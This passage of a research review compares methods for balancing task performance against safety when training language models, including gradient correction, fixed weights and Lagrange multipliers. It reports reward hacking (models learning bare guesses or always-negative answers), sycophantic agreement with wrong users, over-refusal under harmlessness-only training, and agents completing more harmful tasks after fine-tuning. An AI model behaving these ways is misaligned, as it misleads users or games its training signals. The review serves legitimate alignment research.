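In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to helpfulness and harmlessness. MGDA favours the objective with the shorter gradient, so their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p. It then finds the shortest combination of the rescaled gradients. They tried p = 1 and p = 2.

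With two objectives, GAPO at p = 1 is MGDA with normalised gradients, and at p = 2 it moves in the same direction as PCGrad whenever the gradients conflict. In the running example, with gradients of (4, 1) and (−1, 1), the p = 2 update is (0.088, 0.147), a scaled-down version of PCGrad's (2.21, 3.68).

These equivalences assume that GAPO uses the full gradients, but Li and colleagues use only the last layer's gradients to save memory. The two objectives' gradients can agree in that layer but conflict over the whole model, or the reverse, so the guarantee that both objectives improve no longer covers the whole update. Sampling noise also lengthens the measured gradients, so GAPO gives the noisier objective less weight.

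Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. One model scored the answers for helpfulness and another scored them for harmlessness. The table gives the average of each score on held-out prompts and the percentage of answers classed as harmless.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
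| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF (adaptive multiplier) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL (adaptive reward weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The two objectives compete here. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, and the one trained only for helpfulness became much less safe. GAPO scored better than plain MGDA on both objectives. But the models that produced the test scores had also supplied the training rewards, so the table mainly shows how well each method optimised its own training signal. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones, and GAPO with p = 1 again did well on both helpfulness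 and harmlessness.

A second experiment includes the fixed-weight baseline missing from the table. Li and colleagues trained models on weighted sums of the two rewards, with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and compared them with a variant of GAPO that applies the same weights to normalised gradients. The variant did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted reward did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The variant does not use multiple-gradient descent, so any benefit comes from normalising the gradients. Four settings show the trade-off only coarsely, but this is a fairer test than a comparison with a single untuned weight.

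### Conflict between preference losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both sampling and a separate reward model. It trains on a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. If m is the change in log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) since the start of training, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·m)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to m. At the start of training m is zero, so every objective has a loss of 0.69. If helpfulness and safety rank the same two responses in opposite orders, their initial gradients on that pair are exactly opposite, and no gradient correction can improve both.

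Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (*MGDA-DECOUPLED*, 2026) keep a separate DPO loss for each objective. Their method divides each gradient by its current loss, finds the MGDA weights for these rescaled gradients, and applies the weights to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss but a short gradient gets more weight, because it is probably far from its optimum. In a two-parameter test problem where both losses have the same minimum, the method reached it in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights, while plain MGDA stalled.

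The method loses MGDA's guarantee because it calculates the weights for one set of gradients and applies them to another. In the running example, equal losses give MGDA's usual safety weight of 4. If the safety loss is a quarter of the task loss, the weight falls to about 0.66. This is below the 1.5 needed to avoid raising the safety loss, so training would worsen an objective that it had nearly satisfied.

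Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models of 0.5 and 2.6 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Safety was not one of the objectives. The fixed-weight baseline used equal, untuned weights. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the best ones in the dataset, and each model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. On the larger model, the method beat equal weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on every objective. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, so these small gaps are weak evidence that the method is better than equal weights.

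The four objectives may also conflict too little to need correcting. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that all four datasets draw on the same pool of responses, and that DPO's pull towards the starting model makes the gradients more alike.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts CAGrad to DPO. Its method, RACO, starts from the objectives' gradients combined using the user's weights, instead of their average, and adds a correction that helps the objective doing worst. Chen and colleagues warn that noisy gradients in a large model can make this correction overshoot towards an objective the user cares less about. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it.

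For example, suppose the user weights the task at 0.8 and safety at 0.2, while CAGrad's correction would weight the task at 0.3 and safety at 0.7. RACO caps the safety weight at 0.2, which reduces safety's share of the correction from 70% to 40%, and then rescales the correction to its usual length. If CAGrad puts all the weight on one objective, this rescaling cancels the effect of the cap. In other cases, the cap can weaken the correction's help for a neglected safety objective, so the user's choice of weights still matters a great deal.

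RACO's convergence theorem implies the same limitation as CAGrad's, that any point to which training converges is a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, where fixed-weight training with exact gradients would also stop. A second theorem shows that capping can speed up progress when there are two objectives, but this is progress on the weighted loss, which can fall while the safety loss rises. The theory assumes exact gradients, while the algorithm estimates them from small batches.

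Chen and colleagues applied RACO to summarisation and to a task with safety as an objective. They report better trade-offs than earlier preference-training methods, including a weighted sum of DPO losses, on models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The weighted sum converges to the same kind of point as RACO, so the strength of this result depends on how thoroughly they varied the sum's weights.

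### Protecting general ability without detecting conflict

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, reverse the roles in GuardSpace by training only for safety and protecting general ability. Before training, their method, NSPO, records the inputs to each weight matrix on general text and uses them to build the same kind of null-space projector as GuardSpace, treating eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. During GRPO training on safety rewards, it multiplies every policy gradient by this projector.

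As in GuardSpace, the projection leaves each matrix's output on the recorded inputs unchanged. A step along the projected gradient still improves safety to first order, unless the projection removes the gradient entirely. Both results hold for plain gradient steps, but AdamW can weaken them, as it can for SPF.

NSPO applies the same projection at every step whatever the gradients are, so sampling noise cannot cause it to miss a conflict or respond to a false one. But like OGPSA, it discards parts of the safety gradient that would have helped general ability. NSPO also removes GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, on the grounds that this penalty opposes safety training.

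Niu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 40% of the human-annotated safety data in PKU-SafeRLHF. They report better results than existing methods on seven safety benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability.

The Llama baselines for NSPO show how much the choice of data matters. The original model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.5%. DPO lowered it to 5.7% with safety preferences and raised it to 57.3% with helpfulness preferences. A mixture of the two still raised it, to 15.6%. Other proportions might have done better, and a fair comparison with NSPO would need to include them.

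### Two gradients that mostly agree

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of corrected gradients with summed rewards. The method keeps a separate objective for each reward, computes both full gradients on every minibatch, and combines them according to the sign of their inner product.

If the gradients conflict, the developer can use one of two rules. PCGrad's symmetric rule is for equally important objectives and projects both gradients. The primary–secondary rule projects only the secondary gradient, then adds it to the primary one. When safety is the primary objective, the second rule is the same as SafeGrad's update with ρ = 1.

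When the gradients agree, PCGrad would add them, but ORPG also reduces the influence of the longer one. It replaces each gradient's length with its square root, combines the results, and rescales this second combination to the length of the plain sum. It then mixes the two, giving the second combination a share of 0.25 times the cosine. Finally, it restores the length of the plain sum, so only the direction changes.

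This adjustment is small. Suppose one gradient is four times as long as the other and their cosine is 0.6. The second combination then gets a share of 0.15, and the ratio of the two contributions falls from 4 to about 3.5. Raising the weight on the objective with the shorter gradient by 13% would give the same direction. Even if one gradient is ten times as long, the equivalent increase is only 29%.

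In the first experiment, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general instructions, with rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. They used the symmetric rule because neither objective had priority. The table gives average scores on three sets of prompts over three training runs. The methods in the last four rows keep the two gradients separate.

| Training | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
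| GRPO on summed rewards | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Projection of conflicting gradients only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Adjustment of agreeing gradients only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Projection made little difference because the gradients rarely conflicted. Neither the plain sum nor the projection-only version had any conflicts in 100 training steps, and their average cosine stayed above 0.5. The two versions therefore followed the same rule throughout, so the gap between their scores can only reflect random variation. In ORPG, conflicts appeared only in the last third of training, on 19% of updates. Adding projection to the adjustment raised the scores by 0.026 and 0.045.

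The high cosines have at least two possible explanations. Usefulness and harmlessness may rarely compete on ordinary instructions, or the shared attempts may have pushed the cosine towards the correlation between the two rewards. The late conflicts appeared only in the two versions that reached the highest rewards, as one would expect if those models had already made the improvements that help both objectives.

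Changes in scoring explain more of the gain in harmlessness than the new combination rule does. Simply summing the separate gradients produced 0.284 points of the 0.493-point advantage over GRPO. That version subtracts each reward's group mean but, instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation, uses one scale for both rewards across the whole batch, which largely avoids the distortion described earlier. It also clips the two objectives separately, which limits how much each can gain from one change in a token's probability.

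Most of the gain in usefulness came from adjusting the gradients that agree. This small change in direction had a surprisingly large effect. Halving the strength of the adjustment still gave a usefulness score of 5.482. Fang and colleagues kept both reward weights at 1, so they did not test whether a slightly different fixed weight would work as well.

The reported variation between runs is also puzzling. The standard deviation of the average usefulness score was 0.073 for the plain sum but only 0.0004 for ORPG. Random sampling of the responses would normally cause more variation than 0.0004, unless the trained model gave almost the same answer each time. The experiment includes no tool use, and it does not measure refusal of harmful requests directly because the reward models used in training also produced the test scores.

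The second experiment had no safety objective. It rewarded correct mathematical answers and, as a secondary objective, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. All the versions with separate gradients compared lengths only among the correct attempts at each problem.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 60.7% | 1,568 |
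| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| Projection of conflicting gradients only | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| Adjustment of agreeing gradients only | 65.5% | 2,457 |
| ORPG (both) | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG was 6.0 percentage points more accurate than GRPO, and the plain sum was 5.3 points more accurate than GRPO. About nine tenths of ORPG's improvement therefore came from changes other than correcting for conflict, probably mainly from no longer rewarding short wrong answers.

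## Comparisons with tuned weights and adaptive multipliers

Most experiments with corrected updates omit the obvious baseline, a weighted sum of the two losses with a carefully tuned weight. For example, ASCENT's controls use a single calibration size, and Fang and colleagues kept both reward weights at 1 when they tested ORPG. Other researchers have compared fixed weights with special optimisers and with weights that change automatically during training.

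### What a fair comparison requires

Most methods can trade task performance for safety, so comparing a single result from each can mislead. Researchers need to compare whole trade-off curves, varying both the weight in the weighted sum and the settings of the corrected method. Suppose a model trained with projection answers 4% of harmful requests and solves 80% of the task problems, while one trained on a weighted sum answers 10% and solves 84%. These results don't show that projection is better, because two larger safety weights might have given 5% and 82%, or 2% and 78%. Linear interpolation between those two results gives about 81% of problems solved when 4% of harmful requests are answered, slightly more than with projection.

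The weights tried in a sweep also have to be close enough together. In the running example, with a task gradient of (4, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1), weights between 1.5 and 5.67 lower both losses. A sweep over only 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would miss this range.

Both methods should use the same safety examples and the same safety loss. Otherwise a gain from a better loss can be mistaken for a gain from a better update, as may have happened in the SafeGrad experiments.

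Equal computation is harder to define, because a sweep needs many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a run with mixed-in safety examples took about as much computation as a run with their projection method, SPF, so trying seven weights would take about seven times as much. *AutoScale* (2025), which proposes a way to find good weights within one run, describes the computation this search requires as the main open problem for weighted sums. Correcting the update would have the advantage of avoiding this search, provided that the method's own settings work on new tasks without tuning.

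The best score in a sweep is also likely to be inflated by chance. If seven weights are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.35 points above the true average. Researchers should choose the weight on one set of requests, then test it on another set with new random seeds.

### Evidence against fixed weights

In an early study, *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested an unusually wide range of fixed weights. They trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, using one learned score R for helpfulness and another, C, for harm. The fixed-weight runs used the reward R − νC, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Their own method replaced ν with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while average harm is above a chosen limit and falls while it is below.

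GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive multiplier outperformed them. The seven weights tested span a factor of 10,000, but only two lie between 0.5 and 5, where the balance shifts from helpfulness to harmlessness.

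The runs may also have differed in how strongly training penalised movement away from the starting model. In the multiplier runs, this penalty had a strength of 0.05 relative to the combined reward, whatever the multiplier's value. If the fixed-weight runs used the reward as printed with the standard penalty of 0.1, the relative strength would have been 0.1/(1 + ν), which is 0.017 at ν = 5 and 0.001 at ν = 100. The penalty would then have restrained models with large safety weights much less. This could explain some of their poor balance, but not the result at ν = 1, where the two strengths are equal.

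A more direct test would fix the weight at the multiplier's final value from the start of training. If that run did as well as the adaptive one, the multiplier's benefit would come from finding a good weight. If it did worse, changing the weight during training would itself be part of the benefit.

The multiplier's advantage also depends on the set-up. In the GAPO experiments, Safe RLHF did not increase the share of harmless answers. A lenient safety limit could explain this result, because a multiplier stops pushing for safety once the model meets the limit.

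Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a weight tuned on one task may be wrong for another. They base this on their sweep of α, in which the useful ranges for some tasks barely overlapped.

The paper's equation and its summary of four earlier defences both put α on the safety loss, but its text treats α as a task weight. The finding about overlap holds under either reading, because replacing α with 1 − α reflects every range about 0.5 without changing how much the ranges overlap.

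Differences in gradient length could explain the finding. If one task's gradient is four times as long as another's and the angles are similar, the first task needs four times the safety weight. Dividing each gradient by its length would remove this difference and might bring the ranges closer together without projection. Zhang and colleagues also set the ends of each range by judgement, requiring "significant" gains and "controlled" damage, so the overlap depends partly on how strictly a reader applies those words.

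Their finding that weighted defences weaken over longer training has a similar limitation. On database queries, even the best of the four defences, DeepAlign, let Llama's attack success rate rise from 10.8% after 5 epochs to 25.0% after 20. The results include only one setting per defence, so they do not show whether a larger weight would have slowed the rise. A larger weight would do little if the model had already memorised the written refusals.

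### When a small weight has a large effect

In reinforcement learning, the weight given to a reward can differ greatly from that reward's effect on training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO. The primary reward was for a correct answer. An auxiliary reward was either for staying under 200 tokens or, as a deliberately flawed signal, for answering with a negative number. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

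| Model and auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Auxiliary reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answer | 48.1 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answer | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 48.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 63.4 | 4.1 | 61.6 | 63.2 |

With equal weights, the models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens or to answer every problem with a negative number. Li and colleagues conclude that a smaller auxiliary weight delays this outcome without preventing it. Their results for Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward support this, since every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers. But Qwen3-4B is an exception, as it kept almost all of its accuracy with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. So a fixed weight can work for one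 model but may fail for another.

The cause is largely GRPO's normalisation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. All eight are wrong, and one is short. With an auxiliary weight of w, the short attempt gets a reward of w and the others get 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the short attempt scores √7, or about 2.65, for any positive w. Without the division, it would score 0.875w, or about 0.09 when w is 0.1.

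Li and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of training with three possible behaviours. Without the division, training favours the primary goal whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below the success rate on the primary goal. With a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the success rate has to be above 11%. With the division, the outcome can depend on the model's initial behaviour, and at low success rates even a ratio of 0.001 can be too large. But in the experiments on real models, they removed the division only with equal weights, so it is unclear whether a small fixed auxiliary weight would have been safe without the division.

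Their remedy, in the last column, gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct. None of the experiments had a safety objective. If a developer adapted the remedy to safety by giving the task reward only for safe attempts, an unsafe success would get no reward, but a refusal would still get half of the full reward at the setting Li and colleagues used. Refusing is much easier than solving a problem safely, so the developer would have to check that the model had not learned to refuse everything.

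### Evidence for fixed weights

Research on smaller networks is more favourable to simple weighted sums. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that training on an equally weighted sum matched specialised multi-task optimisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) reached a similar conclusion with tuned weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer et al., 2023) found that the amount of gradient conflict was a poor predictor of model performance, which challenges the assumption that removing conflict must help.

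*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) tested directly whether the weights need to change during training. It took the weights that three specialised optimisers had produced on benchmarks of handwritten digits, street scenes and molecules, and trained new networks with those weights held fixed. The results were competitive with the optimisers' own. A researcher could apply the same test to safety training by recording the safety weight that projection implies at each step, then using the average as a fixed weight in an ordinary run.

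None of these studies involved a language model trained to refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect fixed weights to fail with two losses, but it covers only simple linear networks.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, come closer to the question. They compared ways of teaching a model something new without changing its behaviour elsewhere, and varied the methods' settings to draw trade-off curves. The methods included the following:

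- mixing in examples of good behaviour, with or without extra weight
- a weighted penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model on those examples
- projecting the task gradient to be perpendicular to the gradient from those examples
- Safe LoRA
- adding a DPO loss on pairs of good and bad answers

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, as a controlled test of whether the model could learn this behaviour on medical questions only. About 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects were available. When these were simply mixed into the training data, good behaviour on general questions fell slightly. Giving them more weight protected general behaviour, but the model learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods. Results varied little between runs.

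The KL penalty, one of the two best methods in this experiment, is itself a weighted sum with a fixed weight and a better choice of safety loss. This fits the SafeGrad results, where replacing written refusals with the KL loss made a large difference when safety examples were scarce.

The second experiment favours projection, though less certainly. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model learned to agree with users who were wrong, even when it could give the right answer if asked directly. To counter this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrects false claims about capital cities.

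Projection had the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to false claims, ahead of the KL penalty. But the 95% confidence intervals over six seeds were wide, and projection gave only one point on the trade-off curve because it had no obvious setting to vary. Adding the safety gradient with a variable weight, as SafeGrad does, would make it possible to plot a full curve for projection.

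The choice of examples limited every method. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented the model from agreeing with false claims on that subject, and corrections about capital cities did not help.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A Lagrange multiplier lets the developer choose a limit on harm instead of a weight. The developer states the problem as minimising the task loss while keeping an average safety cost at or below the limit. Training alternates between two updates. The model takes a step on the task loss plus λ times the safety cost, and the multiplier λ then changes according to

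λ_new = max(0, λ + κ·(average cost − limit))

Here κ is the multiplier's own learning rate. The multiplier λ grows when the model is less safe than required and shrinks when it is safer, which gives the task more influence. PCGrad and multiple-gradient descent lack this feedback.

The multiplier takes time to respond, so the model can overshoot the limit. Suppose a model has one parameter x, its task loss is −x, its safety cost is x² and the limit is 1. The best permitted value is x = 1, where the multiplier λ is 0.5. If x and λ both start at zero and both learning rates are 0.1, λ stays at zero until x passes 1. The safety cost peaks at 2.2 at step 17, then the rising λ pushes it down to about 0.5 at step 30. The oscillation shrinks over time, but a run that stopped at step 17 would leave the model unsafe. A fixed weight of 0.5 would approach x = 1 from below without ever breaking the limit,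 but someone would have to know that value in advance.

A smaller κ reduces the oscillation but lets a violation last longer. Starting λ above zero reduces the first overshoot, but the developer has to choose the starting weight. On a concave trade-off curve, such as the quarter circle described earlier, this simple rule may never converge, because no value of λ makes the balanced point a minimum of the combined loss. In that case, the model keeps swinging between the two ends of the curve.

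Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ. This keeps λ positive but makes it change more slowly when it is small. With their first-round learning rate of 0.01 and a cost that stays 2 above the limit, λ takes about 450 updates to grow from 0.1 to 1, but only about 25 to grow from 1 to 2. The multiplier may therefore respond slowly to new harm after a long safe period.

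Constraining the wrong quantity can also hurt performance even after the constraint stops affecting training. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, a multiplier enforced a minimum share of answers, one half, that had to earn the auxiliary reward. Once the model met that minimum, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. With the short-answer reward, Qwen3-1.7B still solved only 14.0% of problems, about as few as with equal weights. This may be because the model was already giving nearly the same short guess on every attempt, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from.

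### Multipliers and group normalisation

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined multipliers with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Each safety cost is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the maximum share of attempts that may break the rule. The multipliers and the weight on the task reward always add up to 1.

They show that GRPO's normalisation distorts the multipliers just as it distorts fixed weights. If training adds up the rewards and costs before normalising, the effective weight on cost k is

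λ_k × (spread of cost k) / (spread of the combined reward)

where spread means the standard deviation within the group. Changing one multiplier alters the combined spread, and so the effective weight on everything else. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each component separately before combining them, as *GDPO* does.

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two versions in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Each rule had a violation limit of 1%. Over five seeds, separate normalisation gave more stable learning and let the violation rates rise to the limit. With summed rewards, the rates fell close to zero and stayed there. Girgis and colleagues prefer the first result because the multipliers work as the designer intended. For a rule that an agent should never break, the second result is safer, although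 a developer would do better to get it by lowering the limit than as a side effect of summing the rewards.

In the second test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned routes for a car under three constraints, each with a target of 99%. The table gives results on recorded driving scenes, with all scores multiplied by 100. Training normalised each component separately except where noted.

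| Training | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Correct direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 49.0 |
| Fixed weights chosen from initial behaviour | 93.2 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 89.0 | 62.3 |
| Multipliers, summed rewards | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 |
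| Multipliers | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 | 77.4 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the car less compliant than before, even though the second put 95% of the total weight on the three constraints. This is evidence against those two settings, but they don't amount to a sweep of fixed weights. In the run with summed rewards, the weight on progress, the main reward, fell almost to zero, so smaller fixed weights on progress might have closed some of the gap.

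The multipliers also missed their targets, except for driving direction, which almost exactly met its target. On harder, synthetic scenes, the three compliance rates were 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. The limit is a training target, and the trained model can miss it even on familiar scenes.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics, with short answers as the main objective and correctness as one of the constraints. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for *GDPO*, but used twice as many tokens. The two results may be different points on the same trade-off curve between correctness and length. PPO-Lagrangian, an older algorithm with multipliers, did about as well as their model, at 89.1%.

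### When an average hides failures

A limit on average cost, like an average loss, can hide failures on some prompts. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a harm cost of at most zero, but they replaced this with a limit on the average cost because standard reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a condition on every possible response. In later rounds they tightened the limit from 0 to −3 to leave a margin. But a model with a cost of −4 on 90% of prompts and +6 on the other 10%, where its responses are clearly harmful, also has an average of −3.

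Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) state the problem generally in *Beyond Average Safety*. Suppose the average worsening on safety prompts may be at most μ, and a worsening above τ on any one prompt is unacceptable. A share α of the prompts can worsen by more than τ without breaking the limit on the average whenever ατ is less than μ. For example, if μ is 0.1 and τ is 1, 9% of the prompts can worsen unacceptably.

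They propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety prompts whose loss rises by more than τ. In their main experiments, τ is 0.1 and the permitted share is 5%. A prompt therefore counts as a failure if the probability of its reference safe answer falls by more than about 10%. This is a strict test of exact wording, and a model that fails it may still refuse in other words.

A count of failures jumps from one value to the next and has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth or sloping upper bound. In the experiments, each prompt contributes

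max(1 + 10·(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0)

where Δ is the rise in that prompt's loss. Requiring the average contribution to be at most 0.05 is therefore the same as requiring the average of max(Δ, 0) to be at most 0.005. The experiments limit an average after all, but it differs from the usual one in two ways. Improvement on some prompts cannot offset damage on others, and the limit is tight enough to guarantee that no more than 5% of the safety examples exceed τ. Among 1,000 prompts, the original chance constraint would permit 50 to worsen by 1, while this version permits only five.

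Their update resembles gradient projection with feedback from the current level of safety. Let g be the average contribution minus the permitted 0.05, so that g is positive when the model breaks the limit. The method leaves the task gradient alone if the next step would respect the condition below, and otherwise adds the smallest multiple of g's gradient that restores it:

rate of change of g ≤ −κ·g

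In the running example, let (−1, 1) be the gradient of g. The multiple is then (3 + κg)/2. With κ = 10, it is 0.5 when g is −0.2, which gives an update of (3.5, 1.5) that uses some of the remaining margin. When g is zero, the multiple is 1.5 and the update is (2.5, 2.5), the same as one-sided projection. When g is 0.2, the multiple is 2.5 and the update is (1.5, 3.5), which improves safety. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight responds at once, because the method recalculates it at every step.

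The guarantee that training stays within the limit assumes exact gradients and continuous movement. With small batches, the estimate of g can be too high or too low, especially when few prompts fail. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the limit to allow for these errors.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 task examples were harmful, and the safety set had 5,000 examples. They report that the method consistently outperformed seven existing defences across three tasks and three seeds. But they tuned the settings of their own method, while they took the other defences' settings from the original papers where possible. Those settings may not suit data that is half harmful. The safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails, so the results do not show whether limiting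 failures on one collection of prompts also limits them on another.

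## What task training does to compliance in language-model agents

An agent acts over many steps, so it can break a rule without answering a harmful question. Its compliance includes refusing harmful jobs, staying within its permissions and stopping when an authorised person tells it to. Research on agents has mostly compared behaviour before and after training. Task training can clearly weaken an agent's compliance, but it is much less clear that gradient conflict is the reason.

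### Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on demonstrations of harmless work, with no safety term in the training loss. They trained three open models as web agents and, separately, as coding agents. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash only for coding. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

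| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
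| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues also say that refusals fell consistently, but two of the three web agents refused slightly more often.

Fine-tuning increases harmful completions partly by making agents more skilled. The web percentages are consistent with a test of 63 harmful tasks, on which Qwen's refusals rose from 2 to 8 and its completions from 9 to 36. Because refusals rose, a drop in refusals cannot explain the 27 extra completions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither refused nor completed 52 of the tasks, probably because it was a poor web agent. Llama's refusals on the same test fell from 20 to 5, so it also lost some willingness to refuse.

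Whether an improvement in an agent's skill causes gradient conflict depends on the safety loss. If the loss is the expected number of harmful tasks completed, learning to click the right button lowers the task loss and raises the safety loss, so the gradients conflict. The same improvement causes no conflict if the loss is based on written refusals and the model remains as willing to refuse as before.

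The fine-tuned models could still refuse harmful tasks. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned Llama web agent to begin its responses with "I can't", it refused every harmful task, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used a language model to propose other openings and kept those that scored best on both refusals and task success. These openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, and lowered task performance by 1.8%. The method needs no further training, so it uses neither a loss weight nor a gradient correction.

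The training data can matter as much as the task. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on several agent datasets. Their scores fell by similar amounts on general tests of safety and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how they misbehaved as agents. Removing harmful actions from the data did not remove the misbehaviour. When nobody had prompted for harmful actions, the result depended on which model had generated the data.

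According to *ClawSafety* (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) mainly found that safety training survives later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off differs between agents and chat models. Safety training can also damage an agent's abilities. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on agent safety data reduced its success on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%.

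### Search training and a penalty on an internal direction

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool, rewarding correct answers and correct format. They then gave the models harmful requests and used another language model to grade the refusals and the safety of each search query.

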